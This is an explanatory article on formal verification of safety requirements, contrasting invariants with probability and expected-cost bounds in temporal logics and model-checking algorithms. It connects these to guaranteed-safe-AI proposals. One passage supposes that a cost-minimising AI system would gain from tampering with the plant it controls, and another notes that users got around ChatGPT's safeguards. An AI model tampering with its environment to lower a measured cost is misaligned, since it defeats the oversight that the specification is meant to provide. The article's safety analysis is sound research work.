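# Verifying Safety Invariants and Verifying Expected-Cost Bounds

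## Two kinds of safety requirement and the models they are checked on

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system in a mathematical model, writes the requirement in a precise notation, and runs an algorithm that either proves that the model meets the requirement or shows that it doesn't. In model checking, the algorithm works through every state of the model. Neural network verification, a younger field, has the same aim for trained networks, whose behaviour depends on learned numerical parameters rather than on rules a person wrote.

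Safety requirements fall into two kinds. An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach, such as two trains never occupying the same stretch of track or a drug pump never exceeding the prescribed dose. A quantitative requirement sets a threshold for a number, which can be the probability of a bad event or an expected cost, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Proving an invariant requires a model of what can happen, while checking a quantitative requirement also requires knowing how often it happens. Anyone who wants proven safety guarantees for an AI system has to decide which kind to ask for, because a system with a low expected cost can still violate an invariant.

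### Models with and without probabilities

A transition system is a set of states, one of them the initial state, together with the possible steps between them. It contains no probabilities. The basic question about it is reachability, which is whether some sequence of steps leads from the initial state into a given set of states. An invariant holds when no such sequence leads to a state that violates it.

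A Markov chain assigns a probability P(*s*, *s′*) to each step from a state *s* to a state *s′*, and the probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The steps with a probability above zero make up the support of the chain. Removing the probabilities but keeping the support leaves a transition system.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state offers a set of actions, and the chosen action *a* fixes the probability distribution δ(*s*, *a*) over the next states. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace the idea to a problem that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A machine produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down, and its owner must decide when to inspect it, when to repair it and when to wait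 for a defective item to appear. A policy is a rule for making such decisions. It may depend only on the current state or on the whole history, and it may choose actions at random. Fixing a policy removes the open choices, so the MDP then behaves as a Markov chain.

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) also uses the choices to represent an environment whose behaviour is unknown, concurrent components that run in an unpredictable order, or parts of a design that the engineer has left open. In those cases the requirement has to hold under every policy, whereas one policy that meets it is enough when a controller makes the choices.

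A small invented plant, similar to Bellman's machine, has four states: Running, Warning, Finished and Accident. It starts in Running, and each visit to Running costs 1. From there it goes to Finished with probability 0.9 and to Warning with probability 0.1. The operator has a choice only in Warning. The action "halt" costs 20 and leads to Finished. The action "continue" costs nothing and leads back to Running with probability 0.99 or to Accident with probability 0.01, at a cost of 1,000. Finished and Accident are final, and the plant incurs no further cost there. Forejt and colleagues sum costs up to the arrival in a target state and exclude the target's own cost, so the 1,000 must be assigned to the step into Accident. Each visit to Running ends the run with probability at least 0.9, so the average total cost is finite under any policy.

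### Three forms of requirement

For the plant, the natural invariant is that it never enters Accident. A probability bound might require that it enter Accident with probability at most 0.002, and an expected-cost bound might require an average total cost of at most 2.5 per run. The invariant is a qualitative property, which means it concerns whether something is possible, is impossible, or has probability exactly 0 or 1. Probability bounds with thresholds between 0 and 1, and all expected-cost bounds, are quantitative properties.

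Always halting and always continuing are the only two policies for the plant that use neither randomness nor memory. Forejt and colleagues explain that policies of this type always attain the smallest and largest probability of reaching a target, and the smallest and largest expected cost of reaching it. The probability and expected cost under any other policy for the plant therefore lie within the range set by these two. The table adds a randomised policy that continues at one warning in 100 and halts at the rest.

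| Policy in Warning | Accident probability | Expected cost | Never Accident | Probability at most 0.002 | Cost at most 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | 0 | 3 | holds | holds | fails |
| Continue at 1 in 100 | about 0.00001 | about 2.99 | fails | holds | fails |
| Always continue | 0.00111 | 2.22 | fails | holds | holds |

The lower-cost policy violates the invariant, and the policy that satisfies the invariant exceeds the cost bound. At each warning, an accident costing 1,000 with probability 0.01 adds only 10 to the expected cost, while halting always costs 20. Halting becomes the lower-cost policy once an accident costs more than about 1,703, so whoever sets the accident cost also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the lowest-cost policy risks an accident. An invariant includes no costs, so a wrong cost estimate cannot affect it, but it would still require halting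 even if halting cost 20 million.

### How the forms relate

In a finite model with a fixed policy, an invariant holds exactly when the probability of violating it is 0. If some path leads to Accident, it does so in finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so their product is also positive. If no path leads there, the probability is 0. With a continuum of states, a violation can be possible and still have probability 0, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 can equal one half even though the probability of that is 0.

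An expected cost also yields a probability bound, through Markov's inequality. For any quantity *C* that cannot be negative, and any *a* above zero,

Pr(*C* ≥ *a*) ≤ E[*C*] / *a*.

The outcomes in which *C* reaches *a* contribute at least *a* · Pr(*C* ≥ *a*) to the average, and the remaining outcomes cannot lower it. In the plant, every run with an accident costs at least 1,000. The continuing policy has an expected cost of 2.22, so its accident probability is at most 0.00222, which is twice the true figure. The halting policy can never cause an accident, yet the inequality gives it a worse bound of 3/1,000 = 0.003.

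The slack comes from costs unrelated to accidents. If the designer assigns the cost of 1,000 to an accident and no cost to anything else, the expected cost falls to 1.11 for continuing and 0 for halting. Markov's inequality then gives the exact probability of an accident when continuing, 0.00111. The expected cost of 0 does establish the invariant for halting, because when no cost is negative, an average of 0 means that no run with positive probability has a positive cost. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), a paper on learning policies that meet formal requirements, uses the same link between zero cost and safety. Only violations add to its cost, so an episode's total is zero exactly when none of its states violates the condition.

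However small a positive bound on expected cost is, some policy meets it and still breaks the invariant. The policy that continues at one warning in 100 has an expected accident cost of about 0.01. Continuing at one warning in a million reduces that to about 0.000001, but an accident is still possible.

These relations recur in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error under safety constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing such constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One of their inequalities bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state by the expected number of visits to such states, which is Markov's inequality with a cost of 1 per visit. They report that constraints on the probability itself are hard to handle directly, and that most researchers use approximations or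 extra assumptions.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such a replacement works. Over a run of *T* + 1 time steps, the method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(*T* + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(*T* + 1) to each safe one. These costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If this total is at most zero on average over runs, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe is also at most δ. With discounting, which gives later steps less weight, the guarantee has a small error that shrinks to zero as the discounting is removed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the plant, the system never leaves Accident once it enters, and a run of 1,000 steps under the continuing policy spends about 1.1 steps there on average. A cap of 0.002 on expected unsafe steps would therefore reject this policy,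 even though its accident probability of 0.00111 is well within a limit of 0.002.

The seven formulations also include a cap on the cost of each run, which must hold with probability 1. For the plant, such a cap can be as strong as the invariant. A run under the halting policy costs either 1 or 21, and any cap below 1,000 that holds with probability 1 excludes accidents. An expected-cost bound is weak evidence that something never happens because it averages over runs, which not every cost requirement does.

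### The choice in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Developers who train AI systems under constraints usually constrain average costs. Wachi and colleagues count the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular formulations. They attribute its appeal to the cost having the same structure as the reward that the learner maximises, which lets a designer multiply the cost by a weight and combine it with the reward. Their example for language models is Safe RLHF, a method of fine-tuning on human feedback that trades the helpfulness of answers against their harmfulness. Such training aims to satisfy a bound but does not prove that the bound holds. For example, the learning algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* ensures safety only when it converges to a solution, not while it is still learning.

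In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing is not enough, because testers can find failures but cannot rule out the ones they missed. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Their proposed framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a certificate, a mathematical object that others can check without repeating the search that found it.

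In the formal version of the framework, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over next states and observations. If the set always has a single member and the observations reveal the state, the model is an MDP. If the set has several members, the guarantee must hold for all of them, so a modeller can describe people by a range of possible behaviours instead of one doubtful probability. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set.

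A probability bound fits this scheme directly. The number is the violation probability, and the permissible set is everything from 0 up to the threshold. For an invariant in a finite model, only 0 is permissible. An expected cost has to be restricted to fit, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow only bounded reward functions. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which would reduce the pressure to optimise further, whereas an unbounded score can always be improved.

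They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee:

- Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee.
- Levels 1 to 3 consist of tests, at first ad hoc, then standardised, then filled in at random from templates.
- Levels 4 and 5 use fuzzing, in which a tool searches automatically for inputs that make the system fail. At Level 5 the tool also examines the system's internal states.
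- Levels 6 and 7 use searches that would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 7 looks first where trouble seems most likely.
- Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time.
- Level 9 delivers a sound bound: relative to the world model, the true probability of failure is no higher than the value that the verifier establishes.
- Level 10 adds a proof concise enough for people to read and check.

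Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 explicitly includes a formal proof that the probability of failure is 0, so it treats a proof of "never" as a special case of a probability bound. This is mathematically correct for finite models. However, the classification is a coarse guide to what a guarantee is worth, because a verifier that soundly establishes "at most 0.3" reaches the same level as one that proves an accident impossible. The level reflects the quality of the argument, while the acceptable probability is set in the specification, which in this framework should ideally come from collective deliberation about the risks a society will accept. The scale also does not distinguish proofs by which information in the world model they rely on. Forejt and colleagues point out that an analysis for probability 0 or 1 depends only on which steps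 are possible, whereas a bound of 0.002 depends on the probabilities themselves and is affected by any errors in them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the same two forms, describing research on systems that are certain to meet their specification and on systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had already chosen probabilities in its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1*, published in early 2024, before the framework appeared. Under its rule, a system may be deployed if the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most *p* per cent in the worst case over an infinite family of plausible initial conditions.

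In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before, and moved the programme's emphasis to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. The requirements are still probabilistic where the world is uncertain. One example is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For concurrent software, Ammann still wants invariants that hold across every possible order of execution, but concedes that proving them directly may not be feasible.

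## How temporal logics state certainties, probabilities and costs

An English requirement such as "every run of the plant ends" has several readings. It may cover every possible run or ignore runs of probability 0, and it may have to hold whatever the operator does or only under a suitable policy. Each reading has a different formula in temporal logics, which add operators for time to the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or).

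### Operators for time and quantifiers over paths

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. A finished run of the plant simply stays in Finished forever. Four operators describe what happens along a path:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the second state of the path.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds in every state before it.
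- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some point, which is the same as true U φ.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds in every state, which is the same as ¬F ¬φ.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows any combination of these operators. For example, F (Warning ∧ X F Warning) is true of the paths with at least two warnings. A transition system meets an LTL requirement when all its paths do.

Formulas of computation tree logic (CTL) describe states instead of paths. Each temporal operator directly follows a quantifier, ∀ for "on all paths from here" or ∃ for "on some path from here". The plant's invariant is ∀G ¬Accident, and its negation is ∃F Accident. Quantifiers can also nest, as in ∀G ∃F Ended, where Ended is shorthand for Finished ∨ Accident. This formula means that a run can still end from every state the plant can reach. LTL cannot express this property, because an LTL formula describes one path at a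 time and cannot refer to other paths the run might have taken.

### Probabilities in PCTL

Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. An operator P with a numerical threshold takes the place of CTL's quantifiers. The grammar has two levels, with state formulas φ and path formulas ψ:

φ ::= true | *c* | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈*p* (ψ)

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤*k* φ | φ U φ

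Here *c* is a label such as Accident, ⋈ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, *p* is a number from 0 to 1, and *k* is a number of steps. In a Markov chain, a state satisfies P≤*p* (ψ) if the paths from it that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most *p*. The bounded until, U≤*k*, adds a deadline of *k* steps, and F and G have bounded versions too. The grammar doesn't allow path formulas to be negated, so formulas with G are defined by equivalent formulas with F. For example, P≥0.998 (G ¬Accident) means the same as P≤0.002 (F Accident).

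Katoen points out in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that a PCTL formula is Boolean. A state either satisfies the formula or does not, whatever numbers the formula contains. Engineers often want the probability itself, so the model checker PRISM also accepts the queries Pmin=? (ψ) and Pmax=? (ψ). According to Forejt and colleagues, these queries take no extra computation, because the tool must compute the probability anyway to compare it with a threshold.

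Each P applies to a single temporal operator, so more complex requirements need nesting. One of the tutorial's examples requires that, if a system is not operational, it reaches with probability 1 a state from which it has a chance above 0.99 of staying operational for 100 time units. But nesting cannot always replace LTL. Under the continuing policy, the plant has at least two warnings with probability 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099. Nested P operators would set a separate threshold at each stage instead of a single threshold for the whole event. Forejt and colleagues therefore also define formulas that place an entire LTL condition inside one P, such as P≤0.01 (F (Warning ∧ X F Warning)).

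In an MDP, P≤*p* (ψ) holds in a state if the probability of ψ is at most *p* under every policy. In a Markov chain, exactly one of P≤0 (F Accident) and P>0 (F Accident) is true, whereas in the plant both are false, because continuing gives an accident a positive probability and halting gives it probability 0. Negation can express that a suitable policy exists, since ¬P<*p* (ψ) means that at least one policy gives ψ a probability of *p* or more. Each P in a nested formula ranges over all policies separately, which makes such formulas easy to misread.

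### Expected costs and five requirements on the plant

PRISM's version of PCTL has a further operator, R, for expected costs:

- R≤*x* (I=*k*) limits the expected cost at step *k*, such as the length of a queue after 200 steps.
- R≤*x* (C≤*k*) limits the expected cost over the first *k* steps, such as a device's energy use in its first 1,000 time units.
- R≤*x* (F φ) limits the expected cost up to the moment when the system reaches a state that satisfies φ.

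The table lists five requirements on the plant, with an accident cost of 1,000 as before. In the last column, the plant is an MDP and each requirement has the "every policy" reading.

| Requirement | Formula | Always halt | Always continue | Every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident ever | P≥1 (G ¬Accident) | holds | fails | fails |
| Accident probability at most 0.002 | P≤0.002 (F Accident) | holds | holds | holds |
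| Accident within four steps with probability at most 0.0011 | P≤0.0011 (F≤4 Accident) | holds | holds | holds |
| Expected cost at most 2.5 | R≤2.5 (F Ended) | fails | holds | fails |
| The run ends with probability 1 | P≥1 (F Ended) | holds | holds | holds |

The deadline matters in the third row. Under the continuing policy, an accident can happen within the deadline at step 2, with probability 0.001, or at step 4, with probability 0.000099. The total is 0.001099, which is below the threshold of 0.0011. Without the deadline, the probability is 0.00110988, which exceeds the threshold.

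The choice of target can also turn an expected-cost bound into an invariant, because Forejt and colleagues define the cost of a run that never reaches the target as infinite. If an engineer writes R≤3 (F Finished) in place of R≤3 (F Ended), a run that enters Accident never reaches the target, so any policy with a positive accident probability has an infinite expected cost and fails the bound. The halting policy, which costs exactly 3, meets the bound.

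Even if some policy satisfies each of two properties, there may be no single policy that satisfies both. The formula ¬P>0 (F Accident) is true of the plant because the halting policy excludes accidents, and ¬R>2.5 (F Ended) is true because the continuing policy costs at most 2.5 on average. Their conjunction is therefore true, although no policy does both. To require one policy with both properties, an engineer needs a formula that applies both bounds to the same policy.

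### On all paths, or with probability 1

The requirement P≥1 (F Ended) is weaker than its apparent CTL counterpart, ∀F Ended. Under the continuing policy, the plant can alternate between Running and Warning forever, so ∀F Ended is false. One pass through this loop has probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and *n* passes in a row have probability 0.099 to the power *n*. The endless path begins with *n* passes for every *n*, so its probability is at most 0.099 to the power *n* for every *n* and must be 0. The run therefore ends with probability 1, which satisfies P≥1 (F Ended).

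*Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the difference with an even smaller chain, in which one state can either repeat or lead to a second, final state. The paper also proves that "on all paths" amounts to treating chance as an opponent who may pick any possible outcome at each step, including the same one forever. That reading suits a model whose supposedly random steps are in fact someone's choices. If the steps really are random with the stated probabilities, the endless loop can be ignored in practice.

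In a finite model, an invariant holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on all paths, because any violation takes finitely many steps and so has positive probability. Forejt and colleagues call the part of the path up to the violation a bad prefix, since no continuation can undo the violation. The endless loop has no bad prefix for F Ended, because the run can still end after any number of passes. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in any MDP with countably many states, if some policy keeps an invariant with probability 1, then some policy keeps it on all paths.

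With a deadline, ending with probability 1 also means ending on every path. The requirement that the run end within 100 steps has bad prefixes, which are the paths still going after 100 steps. Under the continuing policy these have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵¹, so the probability of ending in time is slightly below 1. An engineer who wants a deadline has to accept a threshold slightly below 1 or choose the halting policy, which always ends within two steps.

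For a finite Markov chain, CTL can express the requirement of ending with probability 1 as ∀G ∃F Ended, which means that an end is possible from every reachable state. If this holds, there are a number of steps *N* and a probability ε above 0 such that, from any reachable state, the run ends within *N* steps with probability at least ε. The probability that it has not ended after *k* × *N* steps is then at most (1 − ε) to the power *k*, which shrinks to 0 as *k* grows. If the formula fails, the chain has a positive probability of entering a state from which it cannot end. Whether the chain ends with probability 1 therefore depends only on which transitions have positive probability (the support), as does whether an invariant holds.

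### Qualitative logics

PCTL with thresholds of only 0 and 1 is its qualitative fragment. Chatterjee and colleagues build on it to define QRCTL (qualitative randomized CTL), whose quantifiers combine a choice of policy with a condition on paths. The symbol ∃ or ∀ means "for some policy" or "for every policy". A superscript then requires the property on all paths, with probability 1, with probability above 0, or on some path. For the plant under the continuing policy, the four conditions give four different patterns:

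| Condition | The run ends | No accident ever | The run never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all paths | false | false | false |
| With probability 1 | true | false | false |
| With probability above 0 | true | true | false |
| On some path | true | true | true |

QRCTL can therefore express distinctions that a threshold on P (F Ended) cannot. That probability is 1 under both the halting and the continuing policy, but only halting makes the run end on all paths. In another respect, QRCTL is much coarser than PCTL. If the accident probability after "continue" rose from 0.01 to 0.5, every QRCTL formula about the plant would keep its truth value, and QRCTL cannot express a limit of 0.002.

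Chatterjee and colleagues defend this coarseness because anyone who accepts a threshold below 1 has to justify it by analysing how much failure is tolerable, which they say is generally difficult. For a randomised scheduler, which decides at random which program thread runs next, they require every thread to make progress with probability 1. Their argument is good where certainty is achievable at a reasonable cost, as it is for schedulers. But the plant's operator incurs a cost of 20 per warning to achieve certainty, and where no available policy excludes accidents, someone has to choose a threshold anyway.

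### What an expected cost hides

Suppose an accident in the plant costs 1,703 instead of 1,000. Halting and continuing then both have an expected cost of exactly 3, so no threshold in R≤*x* (F Ended) can separate them, but their cost distributions are very different. A quantile is the smallest budget that covers a given share of runs.

| | Always halt | Always continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3 | 3 |
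| 90% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| 95% quantile | 21 | 2 |
| 99% quantile | 21 | 3 |
| 99.9% quantile | 21 | 1,704 |
| Probability of a cost above 21 | 0 | 0.00111 |

Cost-bounded reachability lets a requirement limit the tail of the cost distribution directly. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, define it as the probability of reaching a target with an accumulated cost of at most *n*. Step-bounded operators are the special case in which each step has a cost of 1. For example, a requirement could be that the run ends at a cost of at most 21 with probability at least 0.999. Halting meets this requirement because it keeps the cost within 21 with probability 1, while continuing fails because it does so with probability only 0.99889.

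A quantile requirement fixes the probability and limits the budget. The probability level must be chosen as carefully as any other threshold. At 99%, continuing looks far better than halting, with a budget of 3 rather than 21, because accidents happen in fewer than one run in a hundred. At 99.9%, halting looks better.

Hahn and Hartmanns compute the probabilities for all budgets from 0 up to the chosen limit together, which yields the cumulative distribution of the cost. They think application experts may accept a mean as a first indicator but ultimately want the shape of the whole distribution. For an MDP, each point on this curve is the best or worst value over all policies, so different points may come from different policies. In the plant, the highest probability of staying within a budget of 2 is 0.9891, which the operator achieves by continuing. For a budget of 21, the highest probability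 is 1, but achieving it requires halting at the first warning, so no single policy achieves both values.

The best policy may also depend on how much of the budget remains. In Hahn and Hartmanns' five-state example, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.25 with a budget of 0, 0.4 with a budget of 1, and 1 with no limit. The policy that achieves 0.4 tries one route first and switches to another if it returns to an earlier state with no budget left.

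Tail requirements also depend on where the modeller places the costs. Hahn and Hartmanns assign a cost to each combination of state, action and next state, so the accident itself can cost 1,703. Forejt and colleagues assign costs only to states and actions. In their format, a modeller could assign a cost of 17.03 to every use of "continue", which is 1,703 times the accident probability of 0.01. The expected cost would still be 3, but the cost distribution would no longer include the accident's separate cost of 1,703, so the 99.9% quantile would not reflect it. The modeller can avoid this by adding a state with a cost of 1,703 between Warning and Accident.

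### Minimising a cost or keeping it under a threshold

Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible language for the safety specifications of AI systems, alongside combinations of linear inequalities between reachability probabilities. They note that reward functions typically cannot express everything such logics can. The meaning of a formula in any of these languages depends on its labels, and "Accident" is much easier to define for a plant than "harmful" is for a chatbot's advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that trained neural networks could define the labels that nobody can define by hand. Whether such a specification is true in a given state would then depend on what the network had learned, even though its logical structure would be exact.

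A bounded score can still leave a system under pressure to optimise. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores to relieve that pressure, but the plant's cost shows that a bound alone is not enough. The cost is never below 0, but every run costs at least 1, and the lowest average any policy achieves is 2.22 when an accident costs 1,000. A system that minimises this cost would therefore gain from any further reduction, including one obtained by tampering with the plant. Rescaling an unbounded cost *C* to *C*/(1 + *C*) keeps the score below 1, but every reduction in *C* still improves it.

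A threshold provides a stopping point because the requirement R≤2.5 (F Ended) is either true or false. A policy with an average cost of 2.49 meets it as fully as one with an average cost of 2.22. The threshold works even though the cost of a single run has no upper limit, since the plant can pass through its loop any number of times. An unbounded cost is therefore compatible with the aim of Dalrymple and colleagues, as long as the specification only compares the average cost with a threshold and does not reward lower values.

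This relief applies only to the quantity under the threshold. Suppose the operator caps the accident probability at 0.0005 and chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost within that cap. That policy continues at about 48% of warnings, chosen at random, and has an expected cost of 2.65. Its accident probability is exactly 0.0005, because taking more risk, up to the cap, lowers the expected cost. A system that optimises another objective can benefit from using all the risk a threshold allows, whereas an invariant allows none.

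## How model checkers prove invariants and almost-sure properties

An invariant fails only if some finite sequence of steps leads to a state that violates it. A model checker can therefore prove the invariant by finding every reachable state and confirming that none violates it.

### Searching the reachable states

The search starts with a set that contains only the initial state. In each round, the model checker adds every state that the system can reach in one step from a state already in the set. It stops when a round adds nothing, which means the set is a fixed point. The search always stops on a finite model, because every earlier round adds at least one state. The final set contains every reachable state. If one were missing, the system could reach the first missing state on a path to it from the initial state in one step from a state in the set, so the last round would have added it.

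| Round | Always halt | Always continue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | Running |
| 1 | adds Warning and Finished | adds Warning and Finished |
| 2 | adds nothing | adds Accident |

Under the halting policy, the search ends without reaching Accident, which proves the invariant ∀G ¬Accident. Under the continuing policy, the search finds Accident in the second round and can stop there. If the model checker has recorded how it first reached each state, it can trace the steps back and report the path Running, Warning, Accident. This finite path is a complete counterexample, and an engineer can replay it without trusting the search. If the model leaves the operator's choice open, the model checker follows the steps of both actions and reports the same path.

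The method also covers other safety properties, which are requirements whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. According to *Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness*, a set of lecture slides, model checkers can reduce all of them to invariants using automata. For example, to require at most one warning per run of the plant, the engineer adds a counter that records zero, one, or at least two warnings. The requirement then becomes the invariant that the counter never reaches two. This invariant holds under the halting policy, but the continuing policy violates it on the path Running, Warning, Running, Warning. Adding the counter can triple the number of states.

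### Storing sets of states as formulas

A system with 100 on-off components can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many to list. A formula can describe a large set of states compactly. If two bits *a* and *b* encode the plant's states as 00 for Running, 01 for Warning, 10 for Finished and 11 for Accident, the formula ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) describes the three safe states.

*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD tests the bits in a fixed order and branches on each value, and branches that continue identically share the same part of the diagram. One BDD represents the current set of states and another represents all possible steps, so the model checker can carry out a whole round of the search by combining the two. For a given bit order, each set has exactly one BDD, so the model checker can recognise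 the fixed point by quickly comparing the old and new diagrams.

The number of states is a poor guide to whether a system is hard to verify. Burch and colleagues tested the method on processor pipelines with four registers of up to 12 bits each. The 12-bit version had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. For an 8-bit version whose only operation was exclusive-or, the BDD for the possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and verification took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The BDD grew only linearly with the number of bits per register, because a fixed number of signals passed from each bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues expected multiplication, which lacks this regularity, to make the BDDs unmanageable.

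### Searching for short violations

Bounded model checking avoids BDDs by limiting the length of the paths it considers. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced it in 1999. The model checker writes one formula that is true exactly when a violation exists within *k* steps:

I(*s*₀) ∧ T(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ T(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (Bad(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(*s*ₖ))

Here I describes the initial states, T the possible steps, and Bad the states that violate the invariant. A SAT solver then searches for values of the variables that make this Boolean formula true, or determines that none exist. Any solution gives a counterexample path. For the plant under the continuing policy, the formula has a solution for *k* = 2 but not for *k* = 1.

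Under the halting policy, no value of *k* gives a solution, but each failed search rules out only violations within *k* steps. In the plant, *k* = 3 is enough for a proof because there are only four states and a shortest path never visits a state twice. For a circuit with 100 bits of memory, the same argument could require almost 2¹⁰⁰ steps. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) describes the technique as a complement to BDDs that can find many errors in systems too complex for competing methods.

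### Inductive invariants

A proof doesn't need the exact set of reachable states. It is enough to find a condition Inv that meets three requirements, where P is the invariant to be proved and a prime marks the state after a step:

- Inv is true at the start: I ⇒ Inv.
- Every step preserves it: Inv ∧ T ⇒ Inv′.
- It excludes the bad states: Inv ⇒ P.

A condition that meets all three is an inductive invariant. The first two requirements ensure that Inv holds after any number of steps, and the third ensures that P holds whenever Inv does. Inv also serves as a certificate, because anyone can check the three implications. For the plant under the halting policy, ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) meets all three.

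An invariant can be true without being inductive. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley gives the example of a program that starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. Each step adds 1 to *x* and the old value of *x* to *y*. The condition *y* ≥ 1 always holds, but a step doesn't preserve it from every state that satisfies it. From *x* = −1 and *y* = 1, the next value of *y* is 0. The program never enters that state, but *y* ≥ 1 doesn't rule it out. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. Adding *x* ≥ 0 excludes it, and *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *y* ≥ 1 is inductive.

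In a variant of the program, each step adds the old value of *y* to *x* and the old value of *x* to *y*. Now neither *x* ≥ 0 nor *y* ≥ 1 is inductive alone, since a negative value of either variable can reduce the other below its bound, but the two conditions together are inductive. An algorithm that looks for one helpful condition at a time can therefore get stuck when conditions depend on each other.

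### How IC3 finds an inductive invariant

IC3, also known as property directed reachability (PDR), is Bradley's algorithm for finding inductive invariants automatically. It keeps a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Each later frame Fᵢ includes at least every state that the system can reach within *i* steps, but no bad state. The algorithm then repeats three operations:

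1. A SAT solver looks for a state *s* in Fₖ from which one step leads to a bad state.
2. If there is one, IC3 tries to prove that the system cannot reach *s* within *k* steps. It looks for a clause, such as ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b*, that excludes *s* and holds at the start and after every step from the preceding frame. If a predecessor of *s* prevents this, IC3 tries to exclude the predecessor first. If the chain of predecessors leads back to an initial state, it forms a counterexample.
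3. Once no such *s* remains, IC3 adds a frame and carries forward every clause that still holds after another step. If two neighbouring frames become equal, every step from that frame stays inside it, so the frame is an inductive invariant.

Under the continuing policy, the plant's frame F₁ = ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) contains Warning, which can lead to Accident. Warning's predecessor is Running, the initial state, so IC3 finds the same path as the forward search. Under the halting policy, F₁ is already inductive.

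IC3 depends on clauses that each exclude many states. In a system with 100 bits, a clause about three of them excludes one eighth of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. IC3 carries the clauses in a frame forward as a group, so they can support each other, as *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 1 do in the program.

Two older methods also use SAT solvers to obtain full proofs. The first, *k*-induction, checks whether *k* good states in a row can only lead to another good state, but Bradley notes that the necessary *k* can be prohibitively large. The second, interpolation, starts from a search that found no violation and derives a condition that covers at least the states one step further on. Both may have to encode many steps in one formula, which can overwhelm the solver. In *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, Bradley presents IC3 as a way to avoid this, since each of its queries concerns a single step. IC3 is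 often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, but Bradley reports that industrial users have used it to find deep bugs that other formal techniques missed.

### Why extra behaviours cannot produce a false proof

The condition *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *y* ≥ 1 includes states that the program never enters, such as *x* = 0 and *y* = 5. The proof is still valid, because if a set includes every reachable state and no bad state, then no reachable state is bad. For the same reason, an engineer can simplify a model by adding behaviours that the real system lacks, and a proof for the larger model also covers the real system.

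An over-approximation can cause false alarms. Suppose the real operator always halts, but the engineer models both actions to avoid describing the operator. The model checker then reports the path Running, Warning, Accident, which the real plant can never follow, and the engineer has to make the model more precise and run the check again. If the model instead leaves out some real behaviours, any violation the checker finds is real, but finding none does not rule out violations in the missing behaviours.

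This rule applies to claims about all behaviours. If the claim is that some policy avoids accidents, adding actions to the model can produce a false proof. For example, if a plant has no working "halt" button but the model includes one, the model would yield a safe policy that no operator could carry out.

### Probability 0 and 1 as graph problems

Baier, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives the example of two processes that share a resource. When both are waiting, an arbiter tosses a coin to decide which goes first. A waiting process could lose every toss, so it gets its turn with probability 1 but not on all paths. The same is true of the end of the plant's run under the continuing policy. A biased coin would give the same result, as long as each side has a positive probability.

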